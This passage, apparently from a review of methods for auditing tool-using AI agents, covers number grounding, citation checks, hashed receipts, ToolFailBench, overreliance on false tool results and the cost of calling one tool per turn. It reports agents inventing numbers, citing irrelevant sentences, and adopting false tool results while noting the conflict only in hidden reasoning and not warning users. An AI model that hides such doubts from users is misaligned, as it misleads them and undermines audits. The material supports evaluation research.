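After a run, an audit compares each number in the plan with the result of a direct call to the same tool. This works for PEN-STACK because its tools draw on fixed data files. A shop's price can change between the run and the audit, so an auditor of the kettle-buying agent would need the tool result recorded during the run.

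### An algorithm for matching numbers

PEN-STACK's planner copies values, but an agent that writes freely also rounds them and calculates with them. Solatorio (2025) proposes a protocol for such cases in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. The model ties each number to a structured claim, and a verifier checks the number under a declared policy, such as exact equality, rounding or a tolerance. The software that displays the answer runs the check and marks a number as verified only if the check succeeds.

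A small example shows what a check of this kind involves. Shop A's tool returns a price of 40.00. Shop B's returns a price of 34.95 and a stock of 2. The agent answers that shop B charges 34.95, or about 35, which is 5.05 less than shop A, and that it delivers in 2 days. For each number $x$ in the answer, a checker could do the following:

1. Note what $x$ describes (the shop, the quantity and the unit) and its number of decimal places, $d$.
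2. Find the recorded values $r$ in the history $h_t$ that describe the same thing in the same unit.
3. If $x = r$, label $x$ "copied".
4. If the answer presents $x$ as approximate and $|x - r| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$, label it "rounded".
5. If the agent supplies a formula, check that its inputs are in $h_t$ and recalculate. If the results agree, label $x$ "computed".
6. Otherwise, label $x$ "unsupported".

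| Number in the answer | Recorded value | Comparison | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.95 | Shop B's price, 34.95 | Equal | Copied |
| About 35 | Shop B's price, 34.95 | Difference of 0.05, within 0.5 | Rounded |
| 5.05 less | Both prices | 40.00 − 34.95 = 5.05 | Computed |
| 2 days | No delivery time | Nothing to compare | Unsupported |

Shop B may deliver in two days, but nothing in the record supports it. A checker that searched only for matching values would accept the 2, because shop B has two kettles in stock. Working out what each number describes is therefore the hard part, and with free text it may take a person or another language model. PEN-STACK avoids most of this by giving every quantity a named field.

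The agent has to supply the formula because a checker that searched for one would find too many. Twenty recorded numbers form 190 pairs, and adding, multiplying, subtracting and dividing each pair, in both orders where order matters, gives up to 1,140 results. An invented number could easily match one by accident. A developer could instead give the agent a calculator tool. The agent would then copy the difference from the tool's result, and the record would show which inputs it used.

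### The 40-goal test

Ali and colleagues wrote 40 planning goals, each requiring the same six quantities, such as a safety score and a predicted number of unintended edits. That makes 240 fields for each of three models: Nemotron-3.5-Super with 120 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| | Nemotron 120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
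| Invented numbers, no tools, ordinary prompt | 240 | 237 | 233 |
| Invented numbers, no tools, told not to guess | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Invented numbers, with tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals on which the model called a tool | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| Fields with a grounded value | 142 | 129 | 49 |
| Fields with an acknowledged unknown | 59 | 66 | 16 |
| Fields left unaddressed | 39 | 45 | 175 |

The first row makes the models look worse than they are. The ordinary prompt told them to fill in their "best numeric estimate" for each field, and the scoring then counted any such number as invented, so a model could avoid this only by disobeying the prompt.

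The instruction not to guess worked almost as well as the tools. Ali and colleagues argue that it still gives no guarantee, because zero inventions in 240 fields is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%. By the same method, zero failures in 40 goals for the runs with tools is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 9%. The stronger argument for the tools is that their design prevents invented numbers from entering the plan, whichever model is connected.

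The tools could return numbers for only four of the six quantities, so no model could fill more than 160 fields with values. Nemotron filled 142, including all four possible fields on 34 goals. The small Qwen model called tools on as many goals as Nemotron but filled all four fields on one goal.

The Qwen model could do so little and still pass the audit because the audit covers only the numbers an agent reports. On the few goals where a model called no tools, it answered in prose, and the run passed because there was nothing to audit. A kettle-buying agent that replied only that prices vary between shops would also pass.

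An evaluator should therefore report two rates. Let $V$ be the number of grounded values, $U$ acknowledged unknowns, $M$ unaddressed fields and $F$ invented values:

$$\text{grounded share} = \frac{V}{V+F}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{V+U}{V+U+M+F}$$

All three models have a grounded share of 100%. Coverage is 84% for Nemotron, 81% for Claude and 27% for Qwen. Counting acknowledged unknowns towards coverage makes sense here because they show that the agent called the tool and it returned no answer. Ali and colleagues wrote both the goals and the software, and they tested no leading model, so these coverage figures are weak evidence of how the best current agents would perform.

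### When a genuine tool result misleads

Ali and colleagues stress that their rule covers a number's source, not its accuracy. One of the six fields is called `p_durable`, which sounds like the probability that an inserted gene keeps working. The tool instead estimates the gene's activity at a single point in time, and the field keeps its old name so that existing programs don't break. An agent could copy this number correctly and still mislead a user about durability.

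The tool that checks a finished design has a similar gap. If an agent misspells the name of a constraint, the software accepts the request, ignores the constraint and can return a pass. The agent could then report that the design meets the constraint and cite a real tool result.

An auditor therefore has to separate three claims. The weakest is that a value appeared in a tool result. A stronger claim is that the result supports the agent's statement, and the last is that the result caused the agent's decision. In the kettle example, 34.95 appeared in shop B's result. Supporting the statement that shop B is cheaper also requires shop A's price. Shop B's price caused the order only if the agent would have acted differently on a different price.

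### Cited sentences in the SciFact agent

*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether cited sentences, rather than numbers, appeared in a tool result. Its agent works on SciFact, a benchmark for checking scientific claims against research abstracts. The agent can search, read documents, and finish with a list of cited sentences and a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Before accepting the answer, the tools check that an earlier read returned every cited sentence, so the agent cannot cite a document that it saw only in search results. Accidental matches are also less of a problem than with numbers, because each sentence has its own identifier.

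A cited sentence can pass this check and still be irrelevant. For a benchmark claim about the protein FoxO3a and the death of nerve cells, Gemma 3 4B correctly answered "support" in two runs. In one, it cited a sentence about how cells break down their own components, and in the other, a sentence about how cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim. An evaluator who scored the verdict and confirmed that the agent had read its sources would have found nothing wrong with either run.

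Yi and colleagues produced the two runs by giving the same agent, on healthy hardware, search scores saved from healthy and from faulty graphics processors. They could then restore the healthy scores and see whether the agent's choices changed back. This tests whether the faulty scores caused the different choices, which the citation check does not do.

The researchers tried 27 combinations of saved scores and claims with each of two small models, repeating each combination eight times. In three combinations for Qwen3.5-4B and four for Gemma, the faulty scores changed the citations, and for Gemma also the documents it read, in the same way every time. Restoring all the healthy scores reversed the changes. The verdicts stayed the same throughout. These seven combinations involve only two claims, and the researchers had picked the 27 because the faulty scores changed the search results. In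 a set chosen without that condition, citations differed in 5 of 382 comparisons with faulty scores and in 8 of 382 between two healthy runs. A single pair of runs can differ by chance, so an auditor who wants to show causation has to repeat the unchanged run too.

Hiding the documents' titles and text had a larger effect, with every run ending in a verdict of insufficient evidence and no citations. Compared with runs that had the full text, the verdict changed in 57 of 81 cases for Qwen and 28 of 40 for Gemma. The text as a whole clearly influenced the verdicts, but to test whether a single cited sentence did, an auditor would have to remove only that sentence.

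In a separate experiment, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol decided which compounds to test for a heart risk. Faulty scores changed its decision in 39 requests. Correcting the score file after the agent had read it reversed none of these decisions. Returning the agent to its state before it read the scores, then continuing with correct scores, reversed all 39. An auditor testing what caused a decision therefore has to change the history the agent acted on, not just what the tool would return now.

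### Receipts for claims

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a citation and an execution log can each be genuine and still not belong together. For example, if shop B charges 35 on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, someone could attach Monday's price result to Tuesday's answer. An auditor who checked the citation and Tuesday's log separately might find both in order.

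Their solution is a receipt for each claim. It records four things:

- the exact position of the claim in the agent's answer or action
- the cited passage, with its location and text
- the ordered list of events up to the answer
- the version of the source and whether the agent had permission to read it

The software computes a hash for these parts, which is a short code that changes if the content changes, and then a joint hash that ties them together. The auditor recomputes the hashes. If $V$ is 1 when a check succeeds, the receipt is intact when

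$$V_{\text{int}} = V_{\text{emit}} \wedge V_{\text{source}} \wedge V_{\text{trace}} \wedge V_{\text{joint}} \wedge V_{\text{state}} = 1$$

The five terms cover the claim's position, the source passage, the order of events, the joint hash and the source's version. Whether the passage supports the claim is a separate judgement.

Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to another run, and their check caught 1,275. When they moved a claim, a citation with a separate log exposed the change 18% of the time, compared with 23% when they added a shared run number and 99% with the full receipt. The few misses are surprising for a check built on exact hashes, and the paper doesn't explain them.

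An auditor can replay the saved record or rerun the agent. A replay repeats the checks on the record without running the agent and takes about a millisecond. A rerun starts the agent again under the same conditions, compares the new events with the recorded ones, and takes about 17 seconds. Neither shows that a tool result caused a decision, because both leave the results unchanged. Both also depend on the logger recording tool results accurately. If it records a false result, the software will still produce a valid receipt for it.

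### Five policies, and which tests used a model

In the first test, a script rather than a language model copied the title of the top-ranked document for each of 128 records and used it as both the answer and the claim. Every receipt passed, which shows that the bookkeeping works, but the test did not measure how agents use evidence.

The comparison of five policies used a language model on 2,550 tasks, with three runs each. Hu and colleagues do not name the model. Their released package lets others replay one case with two events, but not reproduce these results.

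| Policy | Tasks solved | Unsupported claims accepted | Runs that passed both replay and rerun | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No receipts | 71.4% | 28.8% | Not applicable | 7.9 |
| Receipt for the final answer | 71.1% | 25.2% | 99.9% | 7.9 |
| Receipts for actions that make claims | 72.1% | 19.1% | 99.8% | 7.9 |
| Receipts, and stop at the first passage that seems to support the claim | 73.1% | 12.0% | 99.8% | 5.3 |
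| The same, with a guard against conflicts | 72.8% | 6.2% | 99.8% | 5.5 |

The guard rejects a passage if it lacks a number, name or date found in the claim, or if the passage and the claim contain opposing words such as "opened" and "closed". The differences in tasks solved are small, and their confidence intervals overlap.

Receipts alone did not improve the agent's behaviour. When Hu and colleagues switched on only receipts, the share of unsupported claims accepted stayed at 28.8%. Without receipts, the stopping rule cut that share to 13.5% and the guard cut it to 9.1%. Receipts instead let an auditor verify afterwards which evidence went with which claim.

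A further test directly measured whether passages supported claims. Two people labelled 384 claim-passage pairs, with a third resolving disagreements. Half of the pairs were unsupported, and 180 of those 192 had a valid receipt. A simple rule, which accepts a passage that contains at least half of the claim's words, let through 62 of the unsupported pairs. Requiring every number in the claim to appear in the passage cut this by about a quarter, to 47. The full guard reduced it to 14, and most of that further improvement came from checking names, dates and opposing words.

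The guard also rejected 28 of the 192 supported claims. In the kettle example, it would reject the computed saving of 5.05 because that number is in neither shop's result. It would also reject a sentence that gave both prices, because a single passage has to pass the whole test and each result contains only one price. The six-step procedure above handles both cases if the agent supplies its formula.

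### What each design can establish

| Method | The value or passage appeared in a result | It supports the statement | It caused the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEN-STACK's audit | Yes, for numbers in a plan | No | No |
| SciFact agent's citation check | Yes, for cited sentences | No | No |
| Changing the search scores and running the agent again | Not tested | No | Yes, for the scores as a group |
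| Receipts | Yes, for a passage in a particular run and version, if the recorder is honest | No | No |
| Guard on top of receipts | Yes, through the receipt | Partly, with errors in both directions | No |

All of these methods can check a final answer without the one-call rule, because every earlier tool result is already in the history when the agent writes that answer, whether the results arrived one at a time or in batches.

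The one-call rule matters when an agent could otherwise request evidence and use it in the same turn. If a harness let the SciFact agent send a read call and its final answer together, and ran them in order, the citation check would pass even though the model had not seen the sentence it cited. The one-call rule prevents this, but so does a check that accepts only sentences returned in an earlier turn.

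Receipts have the same weakness as a plain log without turn numbers. Hu and colleagues describe an index that gives each event's place in the sequence, but no turn number. The careful kettle purchase and the batch of three calls could therefore look the same, even with every hash valid. Either the one-call rule or a turn number in each hashed event would let an auditor tell them apart.

The number of calls matters less for establishing causation than what each call returns. The SciFact agent could search only once per task, but that search returned many scores. Yi and colleagues found no smaller set of scores that both reversed the changes when they restored it and reproduced them when they swapped it in. An auditor can also run this kind of test on a batch of calls by changing one result, leaving the others alone and running the agent again from the next turn.

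## ToolFailBench: ignored, misleading and faulty tool results

An agent can omit a correct tool result from its answer or repeat a false one. *ToolFailBench*, which Harsh Soni of UC Berkeley published in July 2026, tests for the first problem. Its tools return values that contradict what a model is likely to remember, and the model has to report those values. But in a test from September 2026, repeating such a value is usually a mistake.

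### Skipped, ignored and invented results

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 in each of finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the user asks for a specific value and the tool returns an unexpected one. For example, a tool might give a stock price of $247.83 when the model's training data suggests about $180. If the model calls the tool and still answers $180, it has ignored the result. The other 250 tasks are controls, which the model should answer without calling a tool.

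Each run has two steps. The model first gets the question and the tools, and decides whether to make a call. If it does, the harness inserts a prepared result, and the model then writes its answer with the tools switched off. Because the decision and the answer are separate, Soni can distinguish three failures on the 750 tasks:

- The model skips the tool.
- It calls the tool but ignores the result.
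- It calls the tool but adds invented details, such as a date that the tool did not return.

The first category is broad. It includes refusals to answer and would also include a tool call that the parser lost, as in Wang and Sang's Qwen runs.

ToolFailBench labels each run by majority vote among a program that looks for the expected value and two language models that read the whole trajectory. The program tends to miss correct paraphrases, so the average success rate is 71% by its labels alone and 75% by the vote. Soni acknowledges that the two language models may share blind spots.

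The table shows seven of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns of figures cover the 750 tasks that need a tool.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool on a control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
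| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except the smaller Llama. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same success rate, but Claude ignored results more than six times as often. When models called the tool, they usually followed its results. Grok ignored about 2% of results in these cases, Claude about 5%, and the smaller Llama 38%. None of the 19 models tested is a current leading model.

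Models ignored tool results most often in finance. Soni attributes this to models remembering stock prices and market values that compete with the tool's figures, but values may simply be easier to remember in some fields than in others.

The prompt also encourages models to rely on the tool. The finance version states that "the tool return is ground truth" and requires models to report a value even if it contradicts what they remember. They may add that the value looks wrong, but only after reporting it. A high score therefore shows that a model follows this instruction, but gives little evidence of whether it can tell when to trust a tool.

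### When following the result is the mistake

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false tool results. The models used web search for 418 factual questions, a second language model (a "sub-agent") to summarise 45 documents, and a code executor for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed only the content that mattered to the answer. For a question about who the German chancellor is, for instance, they altered the search results to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. They multiplied every number in the code executor's output by a fixed factor, which sometimes also reversed the sign.

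The adoption rate measures how often false content that reached an agent ended up in its answer. The override rate is the same measure, restricted to items the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Average of 14 models, plausible errors | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
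| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

In another version of the test, the search results gave answers unrelated to the question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. Agents adopted these answers 12.6% of the time.

Adopting a false result isn't always a mistake in judgement, because agents search when their memory may be incomplete or out of date. The override rate is better evidence of overreliance, but an agent may still reasonably prefer a fresh search result if the answer could have changed. Overreliance is clearest on facts that never change. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. On such questions, false search results overrode correct answers in 54% of runs.

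Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched in 33 to 40% of cases.

The agents often detected that something was wrong. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B adopted false output from the code executor in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73%, but none of the 355 answers included a warning to the user. Across all the models, 4.2% of answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning, and most of those came from Muse-Glimmer-30B.

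An auditor who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of the doubt, and the reasoning is not always available. Google's interface returned a readable summary of the final reasoning in only 3 of the 214 runs in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a false code result.

### Why a grounding rule cannot pass both tests

Let $m$ be the value the model remembers and $v$ the different value the tool returns. The expected answer is $v$ in *ToolFailBench* and $m$ in the override cases. An agent that always reports $v$ would never ignore a result in *ToolFailBench*, but it would adopt every false result in the override cases. Always reporting $m$ would avoid the false results but ignore the correct ones. An agent that has only $m$ and $v$ cannot tell which case it is in. It needs other evidence, such as a second source, a recalculation or a record of how reliable the tool has been.

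Suppose the price tool for shop B returns 3.50 for a kettle. The answer "shop B charges 3.50" is grounded whether the price is a clearance offer or a misplaced decimal point. If the agent replies that kettles usually cost about 35, a strict grounding rule rejects the statement because neither a tool nor the user supplied that number. The agent can therefore repeat a wrong price but cannot explain why it doubts it. A developer could fix this by letting the agent use values from memory if it labels them as such.

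For an auditor to follow the doubt, the agent would have to record more than the value it finally chose:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The doubtful result and the call that returned it | 3.50, from the price call for shop B |
| The conflicting value and its source | About 35, from memory |
| Any check and what it returned | A look at shop B's product page, which shows 34.95 |
| The value the agent used, and why | 34.95, because it matches the product page and is close to shop A's price |
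| What the agent told the user | Both prices, and that they disagree |

Neither test fully allows for an answer like this. *ToolFailBench* switches the tools off before the model answers, so the model cannot check anything. It also instructs one of its two judging models to label an answer as fabricated if it contains specific figures that the tool did not return. A model that reported 247.83 dollars and added that it remembered about 180 could fail for mentioning the second number. The overreliance test counts an agent as having adopted the false value if it chooses that value, even with a warning, but not if it gives both values without choosing.

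Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of the models. Telling the models to compare search results with what they already knew cut adoption by 5.3 percentage points on the same questions, but also lowered accuracy with genuine results by 3.3 points. Telling them to run a different query when they noticed a conflict cut adoption by 4.0 points with almost no loss of accuracy. With the code executor, a similar instruction to check reduced adoption by 9.8 points. Telling the models to disclose conflicts had the smallest effect on adoption with all three tools.

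An independent check might help more. The researchers also altered the follow-up search results, so a second query usually led to the same false answer. The code executor's fault was easier to detect because the same factor applied to every output. An agent could have exposed it by running a sum whose answer it already knew, such as 2 + 2.

### Benchmark tools that do not match their descriptions

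Tools can also return false results by accident. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined 34 tools that are supposed to change stored data, taken from four benchmarks. For three benchmarks, they turned each tool's description into conditions that a program could check, called the tool, and compared the data before and after. For the fourth, they read the code by hand. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one problem in a grader.

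The grader problem is in MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records. When an agent asks to change a record, the harness replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader then uses the success message as evidence that the agent did the task. It does not check the record for the change in any of the 150 tasks that require one. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0 to 71%, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request.

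An agent that tells a doctor it has updated the record is making a grounded but false statement. It could discover the error by reading the record back, because read requests do reach the simulated database.

AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, has 25 tools that change data, and at least five do not match their descriptions. The car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the success message. An auditor who compared the agent's statement with that message would find that they match. Another tool is described as removing cancelled events from the calendar, but they still show up in later searches.

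τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes a tool that sells extra mobile data. Its description says that the phone line must be active, but someone disabled that check in the code. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool for a suspended line, it added 40 GB and an 80-dollar bill. To isolate the defect, they built 1,120 test runs in which the agent suspends a line, buys data for it and reactivates it. The benchmark gave every run full reward with the faulty tool and failed every run after they repaired it. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the defect, so it is unclear whether it has affected any published score.

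Their checking program also detected only 11 of the 44 faults they planted in real tools. They found most of the original defects by reading the source code, so a tool that passes the program may still be faulty.

### Same result, different file

Even when a tool is accurate, the way the harness delivers its output can change the agent's answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the history; in another, it saved the report to a file and returned only a table of contents, so the agent had to open the file. In both, the prompt included instructions to call only one tool per turn and to base the answer on the simulator's output, not on memory.

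The agents could also have the simulator write chosen values to a second file, which showed more digits. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. When the report was already in its history, GPT-5.1 correctly chose 2.751. When it had to open the report itself, it read only the second file, truncated the number to 2.750 and chose the wrong option. The six-step number check described earlier would catch this error, because 2.750 is not a correct rounding of 2.75065.

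To find out where agents went wrong, Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulator calls that the agents had made. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the simulation produced the correct value, $s$ the share of those in which the agent saw it, and $c$ the share of those in which it then answered correctly. With $u$ for correct answers given without seeing the value,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,s\,c + u$$

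The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. The first three columns cover the 137 questions with numeric answers, and the last covers all 158.

| How the agent got the report | $p$ | $s$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the history | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| In a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| In a file, with an instruction to round correctly | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
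| In a file, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

The agent ran the right simulation about equally often in every condition. When the report was in a file, the agent didn't open it in 60% of runs, and it was less likely to use the correct value when it saw that value. Telling the agent that the report was the source to trust fixed this, but explaining how to round did not.

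The researchers also took 131 unfinished GPT-5.2 runs, each stopped just after its first successful simulation, and continued each one both with the report pasted in and with it in a file. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report pasted in and 61.8% with it in a file. Because each pair of continuations started from the same simulation, the difference comes from how the report was delivered.

The effect depends on the model. GPT-5.1 also lost accuracy, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no clear net loss. An evaluator who compared GPT-5.2 with a Claude model without reporting how the harness delivered long results would leave out part of the reason for the gap. GPT-5.4 still left the report unopened in 42% of runs. An auditor can't see this from the final scores, and can see it in the log only if the log records which file each value came from.

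### What an auditor can establish when the tool is wrong

A grounded trajectory helps an auditor find where an error entered. If an agent reported a wrong price of 3.50, the trajectory shows whether the price tool returned 3.50 and the agent passed on its error, or the tool returned 35 and the agent made the error itself. The record can also show whether the agent had conflicting evidence, whether it checked, and whether it warned the user. In Nian and colleagues' terms, this helps with both the finding on compliance and the chain of responsibility.

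An auditor cannot establish from the same trajectory that the kettle cost 3.50 or that an order marked "confirmed" exists. That requires evidence independent of the tool's output, such as copies of the database from before and after the call. Rerunning the call helps only if the tool works correctly. Rerunning PHREEQC shows what the simulator computed, but rerunning MedAgentBench's write request would produce the same false message.

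## What one call per turn costs: parallel calls and programs

An agent that checks a doubtful price against a second source makes an extra tool call. Under the one-call rule, every extra call is also an extra turn, and on every turn the model reads the whole history again. The model can avoid much of this rereading by batching its calls or writing a program that calls several tools, but it then commits to more of its actions before seeing any results.

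### How the input adds up

Suppose the prompt, including the tool descriptions, has $P$ tokens, and the agent needs $n$ calls that do not depend on each other. Each call and its result add $c$ tokens to the history. Under the one-call rule, the model reads $P$ tokens on the first turn, $P + c$ on the second, and $P + nc$ on the last, when it writes its answer. The total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}(P+kc) = (n+1)P + \frac{cn(n+1)}{2}$$

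If the agent puts all the calls in one batch, the model reads the history only twice, once to write the calls and once to answer:

$$P + (P + nc) = 2P + nc$$

With a prompt of 5,000 tokens and ten calls that add 1,000 tokens each, making one call per turn uses 110,000 input tokens in total, while making all ten in one batch uses 20,000.

There are also options in between. If the agent divides the calls into $m$ equal batches, the total is

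$$(m+1)\left(P + \frac{nc}{2}\right)$$

For a fixed set of calls, the input is therefore proportional to the number of turns, $m+1$. Making the calls one at a time takes $(n+1)/2$ times as much input as making them in one batch, however long the prompt and the results are. For ten calls, that is 5.5 times as much. Two batches of five would take 30,000 tokens, which still achieves most of the saving.

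With the same token sizes, the kettle purchase (checking shop A, checking shop B, ordering and then reporting to the user) takes 26,000 input tokens at one call per turn. Putting all three calls in one batch takes 13,000, but the agent then chooses a shop before seeing either price. A compromise is to batch only the two price checks and order on the next turn, which takes 20,000 tokens and lets the agent see both prices before it chooses.

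These figures don't include the tokens the model writes. An agent that reasons before every call reasons more often under the one-call rule, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. The rule also adds time. If the model takes $g$ seconds per response and each tool takes $d$ seconds, ten single calls and an answer take $11g + 10d$ seconds. Running the same ten calls in parallel and then answering takes about $2g + d$ seconds, plus the extra time the model needs to write ten calls in one response.

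All of this applies only to independent calls. When each call needs the result of the one before, the agent cannot sensibly batch them, so the one-call rule adds no extra turns.

### What caching changes

With prompt caching, vendors can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. This suits agents well because each turn's history begins with the previous turn's history. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the normal price to read them back.

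In the ten-call example, the agent writes 15,000 new tokens to the cache whether or not it batches the calls. It also reads 95,000 tokens from the cache with single calls and 5,000 with a batch. At Anthropic's rates, the input costs the same as 28,250 uncached tokens for single calls and 19,250 for the batch. Caching therefore reduces the input cost of single calls from 5.5 times that of the batch to about 1.5 times, but the agent still takes 11 turns instead of 2.

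The discount applies only if the agent's next request starts before the cache expires. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five minutes run from the start of a request, so after a response that takes four minutes to write, the next request has about one minute to start. If a slow tool or a customer's reply delays the request past that limit, the developer pays to store the agent's history again, unless they have chosen the more expensive one-hour cache.

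In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs from two harnesses and two models. The median run had between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the harness and model. In their simulation of a nearly ideal cache, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, so charging all input at the full price would have put the cost at about seven times the true figure. With a cache that worked half as well, it would have put the cost at 1.45 times the true figure.

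The number of turns in a run accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result accounted for 4%. Some of this is true by definition, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. But cost also grew faster than the number of turns. On Kumar and Pandey's fitted curve, doubling the turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3, because the model processes all the earlier text again on each turn. They did not compare single calls with batches, and they do not claim that an agent could take fewer turns and still solve the same tasks.

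Caching reduces cost much more than it reduces delay. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested caching with four models that answered research questions by web search, using a 10,000-token system prompt. With the best cache setting for each model, the cost of a session fell by 41 to 80%, but the wait for the first token fell by only 6 to 31%. For GPT-4o, caching the full history made that wait about 9% longer. An evaluator who uses the one-call rule can therefore use caching to recover much of the added cost but little of the added time.

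### Research agents with one to eight calls per turn

*W&D* comes closest to measuring the downside of the rule directly, because it varied the number of calls per turn while keeping the model and tools the same. Before each response, the model received a user message with the instruction to make $m$ or $m+1$ calls if it needed tools. The instruction was not enforced, but the average number of calls stayed close to the target.

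The main test used the first 100 questions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The agent could search the web and extract information from pages. When it reached its turn limit, it had to answer with what it had found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Turn limit | 1 call per turn | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
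|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 (9.7) | 45 (9.6) | 48 (9.2) | 53 (9.1) | 56 (10.0) |
| 25 | 55 (20.3) | 62 (17.4) | 68 (16.0) | 65 (15.6) | 67 (13.4) |
| 50 | 60 (31.9) | 63 (26.5) | 66 (21.0) | 64 (18.4) | 65 (15.7) |
| 100 | 66 (45.7) | 68 (27.1) | 68 (23.8) | 60 (19.9) | 63 (15.2) |
| 150 | 70 (49.8) | 66 (26.2) | 73 (21.0) | Not tested | Not tested |

With a limit of 100 turns, the single-call agent got 66% of the 100 questions right, cost \$102.50 in total and took an average of 1,523 seconds per question. With three calls per turn, the agent got 68% right, cost 36% less (\$65.70) and took 41% less time (904 seconds). It probably made more calls per question, about 70 (24 turns of three calls) against about 45 for the single-call agent, but it cost less because it took about half as many turns.

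The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Batches help a lot when turns are scarce, but a limit of 25 turns allows a single-call agent 25 calls and an agent with batches of three about 75, so the comparison partly measures how much searching each agent could do. With more generous limits, the gap shrinks to a few questions out of 100. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, since the single-call agent's score fell from 70% to 67% when the limit rose from 150 turns to 300, and a higher limit should not make an agent worse. Larger batches were no better. With a limit of 100 turns, agents making five and eight calls per turn scored 60% and 63%, both below the single-call agent.

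The researchers also read some of the trajectories to find out why batches might help. In one case, both agents found a document with a university's tuition fees, but the page-reading tool failed to extract the text, and a language model inside the tool made up an answer from the empty page. The single-call agent accepted that answer. The batching agent had requested the same information in several ways and got several different answers, so it rejected them all, searched again and found the right figure.

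This is a useful defence against the faulty tools described in the previous section, and it comes from asking more than once, whether in one turn or several. A single-call agent could have repeated the request on its next turn and noticed the same disagreement, but it would have had to decide to do so. The other agent made redundant calls because it was instructed to make three.

Another experiment varied the number of calls during a run:

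| Schedule | Correct answers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Always one call | 66% | 45.7 |
| Always three calls | 68% | 23.8 |
| One call, rising to three | 63% | 36.5 |
| Three calls, falling to one | 74% | 23.5 |
| The model decides, from one to four | 72% | 26.6 |

The falling and constant schedules both set three calls for each of the first 25 turns, and the average run ended before turn 25. The falling schedule's 6-point gain can therefore only have come from the longer runs or from chance. This weakens the case for using it in audits, where its appeal is that the agent would search widely at first and take single steps near the end, when it settles on an answer.

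The savings did not appear with every model. With three calls per turn, DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 52.5 turns instead of 78.0 and scored about the same, but a large Qwen3 model took 52.1 turns instead of 18.5, and its score rose only from 8% to 11%.

### Tokens and turns in E-Bench

*E-Bench* is often a better guide to everyday office work than web research is, since its tasks include booking a meeting room for several colleagues. Models that batch at least four calls per turn averaged 0.44 million tokens per task, compared with 1.18 million for Seed-2.1-Pro and Grok-4.5, which make about two calls per turn.

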